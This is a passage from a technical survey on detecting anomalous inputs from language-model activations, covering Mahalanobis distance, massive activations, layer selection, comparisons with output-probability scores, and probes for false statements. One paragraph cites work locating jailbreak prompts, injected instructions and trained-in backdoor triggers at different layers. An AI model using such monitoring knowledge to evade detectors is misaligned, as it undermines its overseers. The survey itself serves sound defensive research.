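Mahalanobis distance already includes this adjustment, but rogue dimensions make shrinkage risky. Suppose one of 768 dimensions has a variance of 10,000 and the others have a variance of 1. The average variance is 14, so shrinkage with $\rho = 0.1$ raises the ordinary variances from 1 to 2.3. It also raises the variance of a direction that started at 0.01 to 1.4, so a deviation of five original standard deviations along that direction adds only 0.18 to the squared distance instead of 25. Standardising before shrinkage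 prevents this loss of sensitivity when the low-variance direction is a single dimension.

### Tokens with enormous values

A few tokens can also have vectors unlike any others. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that when Llama 2 7B processes a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers at a middle layer are enormous. The largest is above 2,000, while the median size is 0.2. These massive activations always occur in the same two dimensions, and their values hardly depend on the text. They act as constants that the model needs. Setting four of them to zero ruined its predictions, but replacing them with their average values had almost no effect.

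Massive activations can make a mean-pooled detector measure text length. The largest one in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. If it occurs at one token and the other tokens contribute little to the same dimension, the mean is about 26 over 100 tokens and about 256 over 10 tokens. If all the reference texts have 100 tokens, the standard deviation of their means is about 1.4, so an ordinary 10-token text lies more than 160 standard deviations from their average.

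Massive activations can also affect the last token. In Llama 2 7B, they appear at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. If a text is a single sentence, its last token is also its first full stop, so that token's vector will contain massive activations. The vector at the last full stop of a longer text usually won't contain them. A detector that reads the last token could therefore separate short texts from long ones while appearing to detect something else.

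Sun and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in GPT-2. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in other models they also commonly occur at punctuation and at words with little meaning, such as "and" and "of". The location can also depend on whether the input begins with a special beginning-of-text token. In an example from *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral 7B has them at the first full stop without this token, but at the start when the user adds it.

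The remedy is to leave such tokens out of the mean. A builder can identify them with the test from Sun and colleagues, who count a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median. Leaving out the first token should lose little information, since *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that its vector becomes nearly the same for every input once massive activations appear. The tokens must be removed only from the saved vectors, because the model depends on these values while it runs. A detector that reads the last token can usually avoid the problem by adding the same few words to the end of every text.

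### Silent units in OPT

OPT's feed-forward networks use the ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero, so a unit is active only when its input is positive. Voita and colleagues recorded these units on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of the units were never active. All the layers with many inactive units were in the first half of the network.

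A unit that is inactive on all reference texts has zero variance, which makes the Mahalanobis distance undefined. The simplest fix is to read the hidden states instead, since an inactive unit adds nothing to them. A detector that reads the units can drop the inactive ones from the distance and separately count how many become active on a new text, as with unfamiliar SAE features. This count may be informative, because Voita and colleagues could not rule out that some inactive units respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data.

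Other units in OPT respond to a token's position, regardless of the text's content. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such units together cover every possible position. The position of the last token is the length of the text, so these units are another way for length to affect the score. Reference texts should therefore have about the same range of lengths as the texts the detector will receive.

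### No single best layer

The middle layers are a sensible place to start. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, repeated Skean and colleagues' 32 tasks on larger decoder-only models. Performance peaked between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, 10% to 20% above the early and late layers, while next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer. The 25% to 75% range is wide, covering layers 8 to 24 of a 32-layer model, and it overlaps with the layers where massive activations are strongest. Massive activations have often not yet appeared in early layers, and in the last few layers the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's vector is less than ten times as large.

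A poor result in a late layer may come from the distance measure rather than the layer. Timkey and van Schijndel found that GPT-2's last layer matched human judgements of word similarity badly before standardisation, but that afterwards the late layers did about as well as the middle ones, and sometimes better.

The best layer also depends on the type of anomaly. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) examined the last token's vector in four models. Prompts designed to bypass safety training stood out most in early layers. Instructions hidden in a document the model was processing stood out in middle layers, and triggers secretly trained into the model stood out later, at a depth that varied between models. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a detector tuned to one kind of attack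 may read the wrong layer for another.

### Combining layers

A detector can use every layer instead of just one. For a 32-layer model with vectors of 4,096 numbers, joining the vectors end to end would give 131,072 numbers, far too many to estimate a covariance matrix reliably. It is easier to compute a separate score at each layer, put the scores on a common scale, and combine them. To rescale a layer's score, subtract the layer's average score on normal texts and divide by the standard deviation of those scores.

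The average of these standardised scores can hide an anomaly that appears in only one layer. If one layer scores 6 and the other 31 score 0, the average is 0.19. The maximum would be 6, but using it raises more false alarms. If the scores follow a bell curve and the layers are independent, an ordinary text scores above 3 in at least one of 32 layers about 4% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single layer.

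Min and colleagues treat the standardised scores as a new, much shorter vector and compute a second Mahalanobis distance on it:

1. At each layer, subtract the last token's vector from its vector at the next layer, which gives the change between the two.
2. Score the change by its Mahalanobis distance from normal changes, using a diagonal covariance.
3. Standardise the scores, which gives one number per layer.
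4. Compute the Mahalanobis distance of this list of 28 to 48 numbers from the normal lists, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage.

The last step needs a covariance matrix with at most 48 rows, so 200 normal texts are enough to estimate it with shrinkage. This step also accounts for correlations between layers, so if the scores at two layers usually move together, a jump in only one counts as especially unusual. As a side effect, the distance can flag a text whose scores are unusually low at every layer, even though such a text is very close to the normal average.

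Using every layer can still weaken a signal that is strong in only one layer. In one test on Qwen2.5-14B, the best single layer separated normal from anomalous inputs with an AUROC of 0.989, but the combined score missed 10% of the anomalies. In 12 similar tests on the same model, the combined score missed at most 5%. Someone building a real detector would not have known in advance which layer to use.

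### Why choosing with known anomalies inflates results

Researchers often test every layer on the same labelled anomalies and report the best one, so part of that layer's advantage is luck. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.70, and the test uses 100 normal texts and 100 anomalies. Each measured AUROC then has a standard error of about 0.04. If the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 0.78 on average. The real inflation is smaller because errors are similar in neighbouring layers, but it grows if researchers also try several kinds of pooling and several scores.

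A larger test set reduces the effect of luck, but the best layer for known anomalies may still be a poor one for anomalies that nobody has seen. Xiao and Fan's results show how much such choices can matter. Their nearest-neighbour detector had an average AUROC of 0.78 over all 33 combinations of model and pooling, and 0.91 when they used the test labels to pick the best combination for each dataset. Some of that gap reflects real differences between models, but a builder with only normal texts has no labels for finding the best combination.

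A fair test fixes the layer and the pooling in advance, or chooses them using anomalies of a different kind from those in the test. Hofmann and colleagues took the second approach, choosing $\beta$ and the number of queries with general web text as the anomalies and then testing on other collections. This approach still needs some examples of abnormal text, and the choice may not suit anomalies that look nothing like web pages.

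## Do activations beat output probabilities at spotting text from another domain?

Text from another domain is the easiest kind of anomaly to test, because a researcher needs only two collections of text, one treated as normal and the other as foreign. The published comparisons seem to contradict each other. Mahalanobis distance beat an output-based score by more than 0.5 AUROC in one experiment and trailed by almost 0.2 in another. Most of the disagreement comes from which output-based score the researchers chose and whether they had fine-tuned the model.

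A comparison is fair if both scores use the same model, the same class labels and the same extra text. Few meet all three conditions. Comparisons from before 2025 also used models now far out of date, so their exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Perplexity in a summariser and a translator

In 2022, Ren and colleagues compared scores based on activations and output probabilities in an encoder-decoder model, the PEGASUS summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles. They measured the perplexity of each summary the model wrote, then averaged the last-layer vectors of the summary's tokens and used the average to compute a relative Mahalanobis distance. When the model summarised articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, worse than guessing, while the relative Mahalanobis distance reached 0.958. The gap was smaller for text less like news. On personal stories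 from Reddit, perplexity reached 0.909 and the relative distance 0.998.

Unlike perplexity, the relative Mahalanobis distance used 10,000 web pages as background text. That extra text made little difference here, since the plain Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of 0.944 using only BBC examples.

The choice of vectors mattered more. The 0.65 reported earlier for the plain distance came from the article's vectors, not the summary's. Ren and colleagues suggest that the poor summaries a model writes for articles from another domain look very different from good ones. For some CNN articles, the summary was just "All images are copyrighted". Such a stock sentence is probably easy to predict, so its perplexity is low, but it is nothing like a normal BBC summary. The high AUROC therefore partly reflects how badly the model summarized articles from another domain. A detector that reads a text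 without generating a response cannot use this signal.

The same researchers trained an English–French translation model and tested it on nine other collections. The AUROC of perplexity ranged from 0.34 to 0.66. The relative distance on the input vectors had an AUROC of about 0.80 or more on eight of the nine.

The exception was the collection of legal texts mentioned earlier, which shared many words with the training data. Every method failed on it, including two that estimate translation quality, and no AUROC exceeded 0.52. The legal texts may hardly have been anomalous. If a reference set already contains much similar text, an AUROC near 0.5 is correct, even though the researcher has labelled the collection as coming from another domain.

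### LLaMA without fine-tuning

In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared activations with output probabilities in decoder-only models, using LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They first tested the models without fine-tuning and took the last token's vector as the activation. With 20 Newsgroups posts as the reference set and other datasets, such as film reviews and short questions, as the anomalies, Mahalanobis distance on the 7B model's activations had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.441 for the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

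One near-OOD test used the banking requests in CLINC150, with half of the intents as normal and the other half as anomalies. For example, a request to transfer money might be normal and a question about an account balance anomalous. On the 7B model, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.896, compared with 0.720 for MSP.

Larger models were better at detecting near-OOD text, but the improvement was uneven. The AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on the banking requests stayed around 0.90 for the 7B, 13B and 30B models and rose to 0.951 for the 65B model. At a threshold that kept 95% of normal requests, the share of OOD requests wrongly accepted fell from 57% with the smallest model to 26% with the largest. MSP, which uses output probabilities, also improved with scale, with its AUROC rising from 0.720 to 0.823.

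The output-based scores had a severe handicap in this comparison, so the advantage of activations may be less clear than it looks. The scores used only the first token of each class name, and an untuned model has not learned to write a class name after the input. After a newsgroup post about ice hockey, it could continue with a reply, a summary or another post. The probabilities of "hockey" and 19 other topic words at that position may therefore provide little information about where the post came from.

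The erratic results support this objection. With film-review sentences as the reference set, MSP on the 7B model had an AUROC of 0.905, while energy, computed from the same logits, had 0.368. MSP's AUROC fell to 0.776 on the 65B model, although the larger model predicts text better. A fairer test would have used the probabilities of the tokens in the input, as perplexity and the likelihood ratio do.

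Liu and colleagues found that cosine distance performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance. They attribute its success to isotropy, meaning that the model's embeddings are spread across many directions instead of clustered in a narrow cone. The average cosine similarity between sentences was about 0.5 in LLaMA-7B and above 0.99 in RoBERTa, an encoder.

Isotropy is an incomplete explanation. RoBERTa's cosine distance also had an AUROC of 0.998 with 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, even though its activations lie in a narrow cone. Isotropy may matter more for near-OOD text. On the banking requests, cosine distance reached 0.964 with a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B and 0.793 with a fine-tuned RoBERTa, but LLaMA is also much larger, which may account for some of the gap. Isotropy also cannot explain why the output-based scores did worse, because it concerns only differences between sets of activations.

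Running a model at lower numerical precision weakens both kinds of score. When Liu and colleagues stored LLaMA-7B with 8-bit numbers, the detection performance of Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.991 to 0.955 with film-review sentences as the reference set, and that of MSP fell from 0.905 to 0.874.

### Fine-tuning narrows the gap

The gap nearly closed once LLaMA-7B had learned to write the class names.

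With 20 Newsgroups as the reference set, fine-tuning raised MSP from 0.441 to 0.959 and left Mahalanobis distance almost unchanged, at 0.995. On the banking requests, MSP rose from 0.720 to 0.936 and Mahalanobis distance from 0.896 to 0.958. The advantage of activations fell from 0.56 to 0.04 on the first test and from 0.18 to 0.02 on the second. Most of the original advantage must have come from applying MSP to a model that had not yet been trained for the task.

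Liu and colleagues also tested OPT-6.7B. Without fine-tuning, and with film-review sentences as the reference set, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.982 and MSP had 0.413. After fine-tuning on the banking requests, the methods performed almost equally, with AUROCs of 0.921 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.915 for MSP and 0.922 for energy.

Output probabilities did better than activations on GPT-2. Cho, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, added a classifier to six decoder-only models and trained it together with a small set of extra weights. They used all 150 intents in CLINC150 as the reference set and requests that fit none of them as anomalies. On the smallest GPT-2, energy, which is computed from the classifier's outputs, had an AUROC of 0.958, while Mahalanobis distance, which is computed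 from activations, had only 0.776. On the medium version, they had 0.976 and 0.824. The gap nearly disappeared on larger models, with 0.978 against 0.969 on the large version of GPT-2 and 0.985 against 0.979 on GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The pattern was the same in a harder test that treated only some of the intents in a banking dataset as normal.

Cho and colleagues blame the last token's vector, which training shapes for predicting the next token. But this doesn't explain why the distance worked well on the larger models, which have the same training objective. The jump in performance comes between the medium and large versions of GPT-2. As described earlier, the small and medium versions also have a narrow cone of vectors that the two larger versions lack. A few dimensions with huge values may have made the covariance estimate unreliable. This is only a guess, since Mahalanobis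 distance should correct for such dimensions given enough data.

Fine-tuning also changes the activations, and whether this helps detection depends on the kind of anomaly. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) measured this with RoBERTa. In one test, the normal texts came from 20 Newsgroups and the anomalies were sentence pairs from a reasoning dataset (RTE). At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal texts, Mahalanobis distance accepted none of the anomalies on the untuned model and 24.8% after the best of three kinds of fine-tuning. But when the normal and anomalous texts were news items on different topics, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.550 to 0.877.

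They attribute this to how fine-tuning rearranges the clusters. In the untuned model, each domain forms its own cluster. Fine-tuning splits the normal cluster into one per class, and foreign texts can end up in the space between them. This makes far-OOD text harder to detect but helps with near-OOD text, where the detector has to separate one topic from another. Fine-tuning improved LLaMA's detection of near-OOD text, as it did RoBERTa's, but barely worsened its detection of far-OOD text, perhaps because LLaMA learned to write the class name and did not need an added classifier.

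### Length can give the answer away

Many of the near-perfect results above use 20 Newsgroups as the reference set. Its posts are much longer than the single film-review sentences in SST-2, a common anomaly set. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the newsgroup posts and used the raw likelihood to detect SST-2 sentences, the AUROC was 0.008, another case of the length reversal described earlier.

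The same score with its sign reversed would reach 0.992, so a detector that measured little more than length would do almost perfectly on this test. The reversed score would reach 0.937 on the RTE sentence pairs.

A near-perfect result on either pair is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises domains. Activations can also encode length, for example through massive activations or OPT's position units. Full-length film reviews from IMDB are a better test because length is a weaker clue. On these reviews, raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.755 and Mahalanobis distance on the untuned RoBERTa's activations had 0.990, so activations contain useful information beyond length.

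The same newsgroups can also form a very hard test. Xiao and Fan treated posts from the "for sale" group as anomalies and posts from the other 19 groups as normal. The best of their 330 combinations of embedding and detection method had an AUROC of only 0.75. Many "for sale" posts are about subjects that the normal groups also discuss, such as computer hardware and cars. A detector's score on "20 Newsgroups" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which posts were the anomalies.

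### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio removes most of the disadvantage of output probabilities on far-OOD text. Zhang and colleagues replaced raw likelihood with the ratio between the likelihoods from the original and the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B. This raised the AUROC to 1.000, which activations cannot exceed, from 0.008 on SST-2, 0.063 on RTE and 0.755 on IMDB. They changed only the output score, keeping the same fine-tuned model and using no class labels.

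Near-OOD text leaves more room for improvement. Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio on three collections of user requests and compared it with a Mahalanobis method that Podolskiy and colleagues published in 2021.

- On ROSTD, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.994 and the Mahalanobis method 0.998.
- On SNIPS, the ratio was ahead, with 0.993 against 0.978.
- On CLINC150, the Mahalanobis method was clearly ahead, with 0.982 against 0.917.

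The comparison favours the Mahalanobis method because it used the class label of every normal request, while the ratio used none. Zhang and colleagues think the labels explain the result on CLINC150, which has 150 normal classes, compared with 13 in ROSTD and 5 in their version of SNIPS. With labels, a detector can place a separate centre for each of the 150 intents, which makes a request that falls between them easier to detect. The Mahalanobis method also used an encoder rather than Llama. We therefore can't tell from this result whether activations or labels made the difference.

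The ratio seems to need a capable model. Zhang and colleagues report that Jin and colleagues (2022) tried it with GPT-2 and found it weaker than their own method, which trains a model to separate clusters of normal text. When Zhang and colleagues repeated that method, its AUROC on CLINC150 was 0.902, compared with 0.917 for the ratio with Llama 2. A larger model may add little beyond a certain size, since the ratio reached 0.915 with Llama 2 13B.

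Without a fine-tuned copy, the builder is left with a score such as perplexity, which performed worse than attention pooling in Hofmann and colleagues' test on Pythia-160M.

### Transitions between sparse features

A comparison from 2026 tests activations directly against the ratio, on the same models and without class labels. Shaheen and Mendelson wanted to restrict an assistant to one domain, so that it could reject or redirect other requests. They used the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and based their score on how sparse autoencoder (SAE) features change from layer to layer:

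1. At each layer, rewrite every token's vector as about 16,000 SAE features and average each feature over the tokens.
2. Discard features that are active in a large share of all text, and keep the ten strongest of the rest.
3. Across the reference texts, count how often feature $j$ at one layer accompanies feature $i$ at the layer before, and convert the counts into probabilities $p_\ell(j \mid i)$.
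4. For a new text, average the surprisal of all 100 feature pairs at each step, and then average over the layers.

If $B_\ell$ is the set of 100 pairs that link a feature at layer $\ell-1$ to one at layer $\ell$, and there are $L$ layers, the score is

$$s(x) = -\frac{1}{100\,(L-1)}\sum_{\ell=2}^{L}\;\sum_{(i,j)\in B_\ell}\log p_\ell(j \mid i)$$

Suppose a feature for court cases is among the ten strongest at one layer in 100 reference texts. Pairing it with the ten strongest features at the next layer in each text gives 1,000 pairs. If a feature for legal penalties follows it in 90 of the texts, that pair has a probability of 9% and a surprisal of 2.4. If a feature for cooking follows it in only one text, that pair has a probability of 0.1% and a surprisal of 6.9. A small correction gives pairs that never occurred a probability slightly above zero.

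The score works like perplexity, but measures the surprise of the model's internal steps rather than of the words. In a simpler version of the method, recording only which features occurred gave an average AUROC of 0.84, while recording pairs of features in adjacent layers gave 0.92. The order in which features occur across layers therefore seems to add information.

How feature transitions compared with the likelihood ratio depended on the kind of anomaly. The ratio did better in every test on far-OOD text with 20 Newsgroups as the reference set. The gap was largest on IMDB reviews, where Gemma 2 2B scored 0.998 with the ratio and 0.917 with feature transitions.

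On AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics, feature transitions clearly outperformed the ratio. Shaheen and Mendelson treated each topic in turn as normal and the other three as anomalies. Transitions averaged 0.92 with the 2B model and 0.85 with the 9B model, while the ratio averaged about 0.76 and 0.75. The ratio may have done worse because stories on every topic share a style, so fine-tuning on business news makes all news more predictable. The ratio would then fall almost as much for sports stories as for business stories.

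Feature transitions had no such advantage on user requests. With the 2B model, the ratio scored slightly higher than feature transitions on ROSTD and SNIPS, and much higher on CLINC150 (0.866 against 0.739). With the 9B model, the gap on CLINC150 narrowed to 0.849 against 0.836.

Some of the detector's errors on AG News were arguably correct. With business stories as the reference set, it accepted a story labeled science and technology about a quarterly loss at the computer maker Gateway. With science and technology stories as the reference set, it accepted a business story about Microsoft's messaging software. Each story has only one human label, even if it covers two topics, so no detector should be expected to reach an AUROC of 1.0 on this test.

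Shaheen and Mendelson also applied a similar method to the original activations, without an SAE. The average AUROC on AG News fell to 0.753, compared with 0.912 for the same scoring rule on SAE features. This drop does not show that raw activations lack the information, because the method recorded only which 32 numbers in each vector were largest, not their values. That suits sparse features but discards most of an ordinary activation. A Mahalanobis distance on the same vectors would have been a better test.

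### Using the whole output distribution

An output-based score can also use more of the next-token distribution than perplexity or MSP does. In *RAINPROOF*, Darrin and colleagues average the distributions over all the tokens that a model generates in response to a text. This gives one list of probabilities, $q$, covering the whole vocabulary. They compute a similar list $p$ for every reference text and score the new text by its difference from the closest one. The measure of difference is the Rényi divergence:

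$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \log \sum_v p_v^{\alpha}\, q_v^{1-\alpha}$$

A smaller $\alpha$ gives more weight to improbable tokens. Values near zero worked best, which fits the idea that thousands of unlikely tokens carry information missing from the top few.

The Rényi score, which uses output probabilities, beat Mahalanobis distance, which uses activations, in several tests of text generation. When translation models received medical or parliamentary text instead of everyday sentences, the Rényi score had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.78 for Mahalanobis distance. Darrin and colleagues also tested DialoGPT, a decoder-only model similar to GPT-2, after fine-tuning it on task-oriented conversations. The anomalies were other kinds of conversation, such as telephone calls and meetings. The Rényi score reached 0.86 and Mahalanobis distance 0.84, while average MSP, average energy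 and likelihood all stayed near 0.65. The Rényi score therefore led these other output-based scores by about 0.21, roughly ten times its lead over Mahalanobis distance.

A third test used BLOOMZ, a decoder-only model not specifically trained on German. The task was to distinguish German sentences from sentences in languages the model was trained on. The Rényi score had an AUROC of 0.71, Mahalanobis distance 0.66 and MSP 0.59.

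These comparisons change both the signal (output probabilities or activations) and the scoring rule. The Rényi score uses the distance to the nearest reference text, whereas the Mahalanobis distance assumes that the reference texts form a single cluster. On a large Russian–German translation model, the Rényi score reached 0.74 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.62, but a cosine score that compares a text's activations with those of a close reference text reached 0.70. Part of the advantage of outputs therefore came from a better scoring rule.

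Detecting foreign text can also differ from what a user needs, which may be to filter out bad translations. Darrin and colleagues set each detector to reject about 20% of normal texts and measured the quality of the remaining translations with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one. Without a detector, the average across normal and foreign texts was 48.1. Rejecting texts by likelihood, after some extra fine-tuning of the model for the likelihood score, raised the average by 7.2 points. Rejecting them by Mahalanobis distance raised it by only 2.2 points, even though this removed more texts. Mahalanobis distance can reject unfamiliar sentences that the model translates well, while a low likelihood is often a sign of a poor translation.

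A user without access to activations or probabilities can prompt a model for an anomaly score. Xiao and Fan showed Mistral 7B 100 normal texts and asked it to rate others from 0 to 1. The ratings had an average AUROC of 0.56 over 12 datasets, while the best detector using embeddings from an adapted Mistral reached 0.81. Prompting worked better on the two film-review datasets, where positive reviews were normal and negative ones were anomalies. On SST-2, the ratings scored 0.82, against 0.56 for the embeddings. The examples can indicate to the model that sentiment matters, whereas a distance between embeddings treats sentiment as one small difference among many.

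### Which comparisons are fair?

The table gives one or two results from each main comparison. All figures are AUROCs.

| Source | Model | Reference set and anomalies | Output-based score | Activation-based score | Unequal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, 2022 | PEGASUS | BBC; CNN and Daily Mail | Perplexity, 0.42 | Relative Mahalanobis, 0.96 | Background text for activations only |
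| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B, untuned | 20 Newsgroups; other datasets | MSP, 0.44 | Mahalanobis, 1.00 | Model not trained to write class names |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | Half of the banking intents; the other half | MSP, 0.94 | Mahalanobis, 0.96 | None of importance |
| Cho and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-2 small, fine-tuned | CLINC150; requests outside its intents | Energy, 0.96 | Mahalanobis, 0.78 | None of importance |
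| Cho and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-J, fine-tuned | CLINC150; requests outside its intents | Energy, 0.99 | Mahalanobis, 0.98 | None of importance |
| Darrin and colleagues, 2022 | DialoGPT, fine-tuned | Task-oriented conversations; other kinds | Rényi, 0.86 | Mahalanobis, 0.84 | Nearest-neighbour rule for outputs only |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 2 7B; an encoder for activations | CLINC150; requests outside its intents | Likelihood ratio, 0.92 | Mahalanobis, 0.98 | Different models; labels for activations only |
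| Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026 | Gemma 2 2B | 20 Newsgroups; IMDB | Likelihood ratio, 1.00 | SAE transitions, 0.92 | Fine-tuning for outputs; SAEs for activations |
| Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026 | Gemma 2 2B | One AG News topic; the other three | Likelihood ratio, 0.77 | SAE transitions, 0.92 | Fine-tuning for outputs; SAEs for activations |

The experiments with fine-tuned classifiers are the fairest comparison, because both kinds of score used the same model, labels and training texts. There, Mahalanobis distance and the better output-based score were usually within about 0.03 of each other, except on the small and medium GPT-2, where the output-based score did much better. Activations did slightly better in the experiments by Liu and colleagues and slightly worse in those by Cho and colleagues, so neither kind of score is clearly better for a model that already classifies normal texts.

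Among comparisons without labels, Shaheen and Mendelson's is the closest to fair, though each method used an extra resource. The ratio required fine-tuning a copy of the model on the reference set, and the feature method required SAEs already trained on a large amount of general text. Both can take a lot of compute to produce, but public SAEs for a model like Gemma 2 can be reused for every domain, whereas the ratio needs a new fine-tuned copy for each one.

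A more informative experiment would compare the likelihood ratio with the relative Mahalanobis distance on the same decoder-only model. Both scores correct for what ordinary text looks like, the first using word probabilities and the second using activations, so they could share a reference set and a background set. Also matching the lengths of normal and out-of-domain texts would make it much easier to attribute any remaining difference to the choice between activations and outputs.

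## Can a model's activations reveal false statements?

A false sentence such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya" may have none of the differences that distinguish text from another domain. A detector can catch it only if the model learned something about Surrey or Kenya in training and that knowledge affects its activations.

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect a model's activations to differ between true and false statements. Whether a statement is true affects what people write next. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a writer may add that this is an old misconception, whereas after the true version, the writer is more likely to go on to discuss the other planets. A model that predicts the next words well should therefore keep track of whether a statement is true.

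### Why sentence probability is a weak signal

Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on OPT-6.7B's activations and compared its output with the probability that the model assigns to the whole sentence. These are some of their examples:

| Sentence | Label | Sentence probability | Classifier's score for "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Durant is a basketball player | True | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.99 |
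| Kevin Durant is a baseball player | False | 4.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 |
| Kevin Duarnt is a basketball player | True | 1.5 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.71 |
| The Earth is flat | False | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.03 |
| The world is round and rotates | True | 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.62 |

The first sentence is true and more probable than the second, which differs in one word and is false. But the misspelt name in the third sentence lowers the probability far more than the falsehood in the second does. "The Earth is flat" is the most probable of the five because it is short and probably common in the training text. Over all 17 sentences that Azaria and Mitchell list, low probability detects falsehood with an AUROC of only 0.24, compared with 0.97 for the classifier. They picked the sentences as illustrations, so these figures do not measure how often probability fails in general.

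They also tried an output-based score that compares the probability of a sentence after "It is true that" with its probability after "It is false that". Most of what makes the sentence easy or hard to predict, such as its length and rare words, cancels out, as in the likelihood ratio. On a larger collection of sentences, half true and half false, the score was right only 56% of the time.

### A classifier trained on both kinds of sentence

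That collection has 6,084 sentences on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Azaria and Mitchell made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifier is a small neural network that takes the last token's vector at one layer as input. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning facts about the test topic.

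The average accuracy was 71% at layer 20 of OPT-6.7B and 83% at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. With Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 69% on statements about chemical elements to 92% on statements about cities. Azaria and Mitchell suggest that the models' training data contained more about cities than about elements. The same kind of classifier was 54% accurate on BERT's activations.

The classifier did worse on 245 statements that OPT-6.7B had written itself. Its accuracy was at most 64% with the default threshold, and 71% when the researchers used some of the statements to choose a better one. The best layer also changed from 20 to 28, and they could not explain why. GPT-4, a stronger model, judged 84% of the statements correctly when they asked it directly.

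A classifier may also learn a feature that merely correlates with truth in its training sentences. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a reply to this work, reports that such classifiers failed to generalise in very basic ways when tested on a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

### Subset scanning

Azaria and Mitchell's method needs labelled false sentences, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector. Rateike and colleagues used only true sentences as a reference, then searched a batch of true and false sentences for a group with unusual values in the same units. A unit is one of the 4,096 numbers in an OPT-6.7B hidden state.

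A false name may noticeably affect only a few units, and a distance computed over all 4,096 units can miss the change. Subset scanning looks for the affected units and combines the evidence from several sentences.

For each unit and test sentence, the method computes the calibration p-value described earlier by comparing the unit's value on that sentence with its values on the reference sentences. A batch of 800 sentences gives about 3.3 million p-values. P-values for normal text are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of each unit's p-values should fall below 0.05. A larger share suggests that something has shifted the unit's values.

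**Higher Criticism.** This statistic measures how far the number of small p-values exceeds what chance would produce. For a group $S$ of sentences and units with $N$ p-values, of which $N_\alpha$ are below $\alpha$, it is

$$F_\alpha(S) = \frac{N_\alpha - N\alpha}{\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

The denominator is the standard deviation of the count if the p-values are independent. Suppose 10 false sentences and 20 units give 200 p-values, and 40 of these are below 0.05. Chance would produce 10, with a standard deviation of 3.1, so the excess is 30 and the score is 30/3.1, or 9.7. If the group also includes 90 true sentences, the same 20 units give 2,000 p-values. About 130 of these are below 0.05, and chance would produce 100. The excess is still 30, but the standard deviation is now 9.7, so the score falls to 3.1. The statistic is therefore highest when the group leaves out the normal sentences.

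Rateike and colleagues compute the score for ten values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.5 and keep the highest.

**The search.** Nobody can check every group, because 800 sentences alone form $2^{800}$ subsets. The search instead alternates between sentences and units:

1. Start with a random set of units and a random set of sentences.
2. Keep the units fixed. Rank the sentences by their share of p-values below $\alpha$, and compute the score for the top sentence, the top two, the top three and so on. Keep the best set.
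3. Keep those sentences fixed and choose the units in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score stops rising.

Step 2 has to check only 800 candidate sets for each $\alpha$. Every sentence contributes the same number of p-values, so the highest-scoring set of a given size is the one with the most small p-values, which always consists of the top-ranked sentences. The full search can still stop at a group that is only locally optimal, depending on where it starts.

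**High and low values.** The p-values described so far are small when a unit's value is unusually high. Falsehood may raise the values of some units and lower those of others, so Rateike and colleagues run a second scan with p-values that are small for unusually low values. They flag every sentence that either scan finds. An alternative two-sided scan uses p-values that are small at both extremes. It runs for three rounds, removing the sentences found in each round before starting the next, and combines the results.

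The search produces high scores even for normal text, because it picks out whatever looks most unusual. In a normal sentence, about 205 of 4,096 units have p-values below 0.05 by chance. A scan of that sentence alone could select exactly those units and reach a score of about 62. A high score is therefore evidence of an anomaly only if it exceeds the scores of normal text scanned in the same way.

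### The test on sentences about cities

Rateike and colleagues scanned batches of 800 sentences, 80 of them false, from Azaria and Mitchell's cities collection. For comparison, they trained a classifier like Azaria and Mitchell's on 1,739 false sentences and about as many true ones, all from other topics. The figures are averages over ten random batches.

| Model and layer | Method | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
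|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | Union of high and low scans | 13.4% | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | Two-sided scan | 47.9% | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| OPT-6.7B, layer 20 | Classifier | 22.5% | 0.33 | 0.74 |
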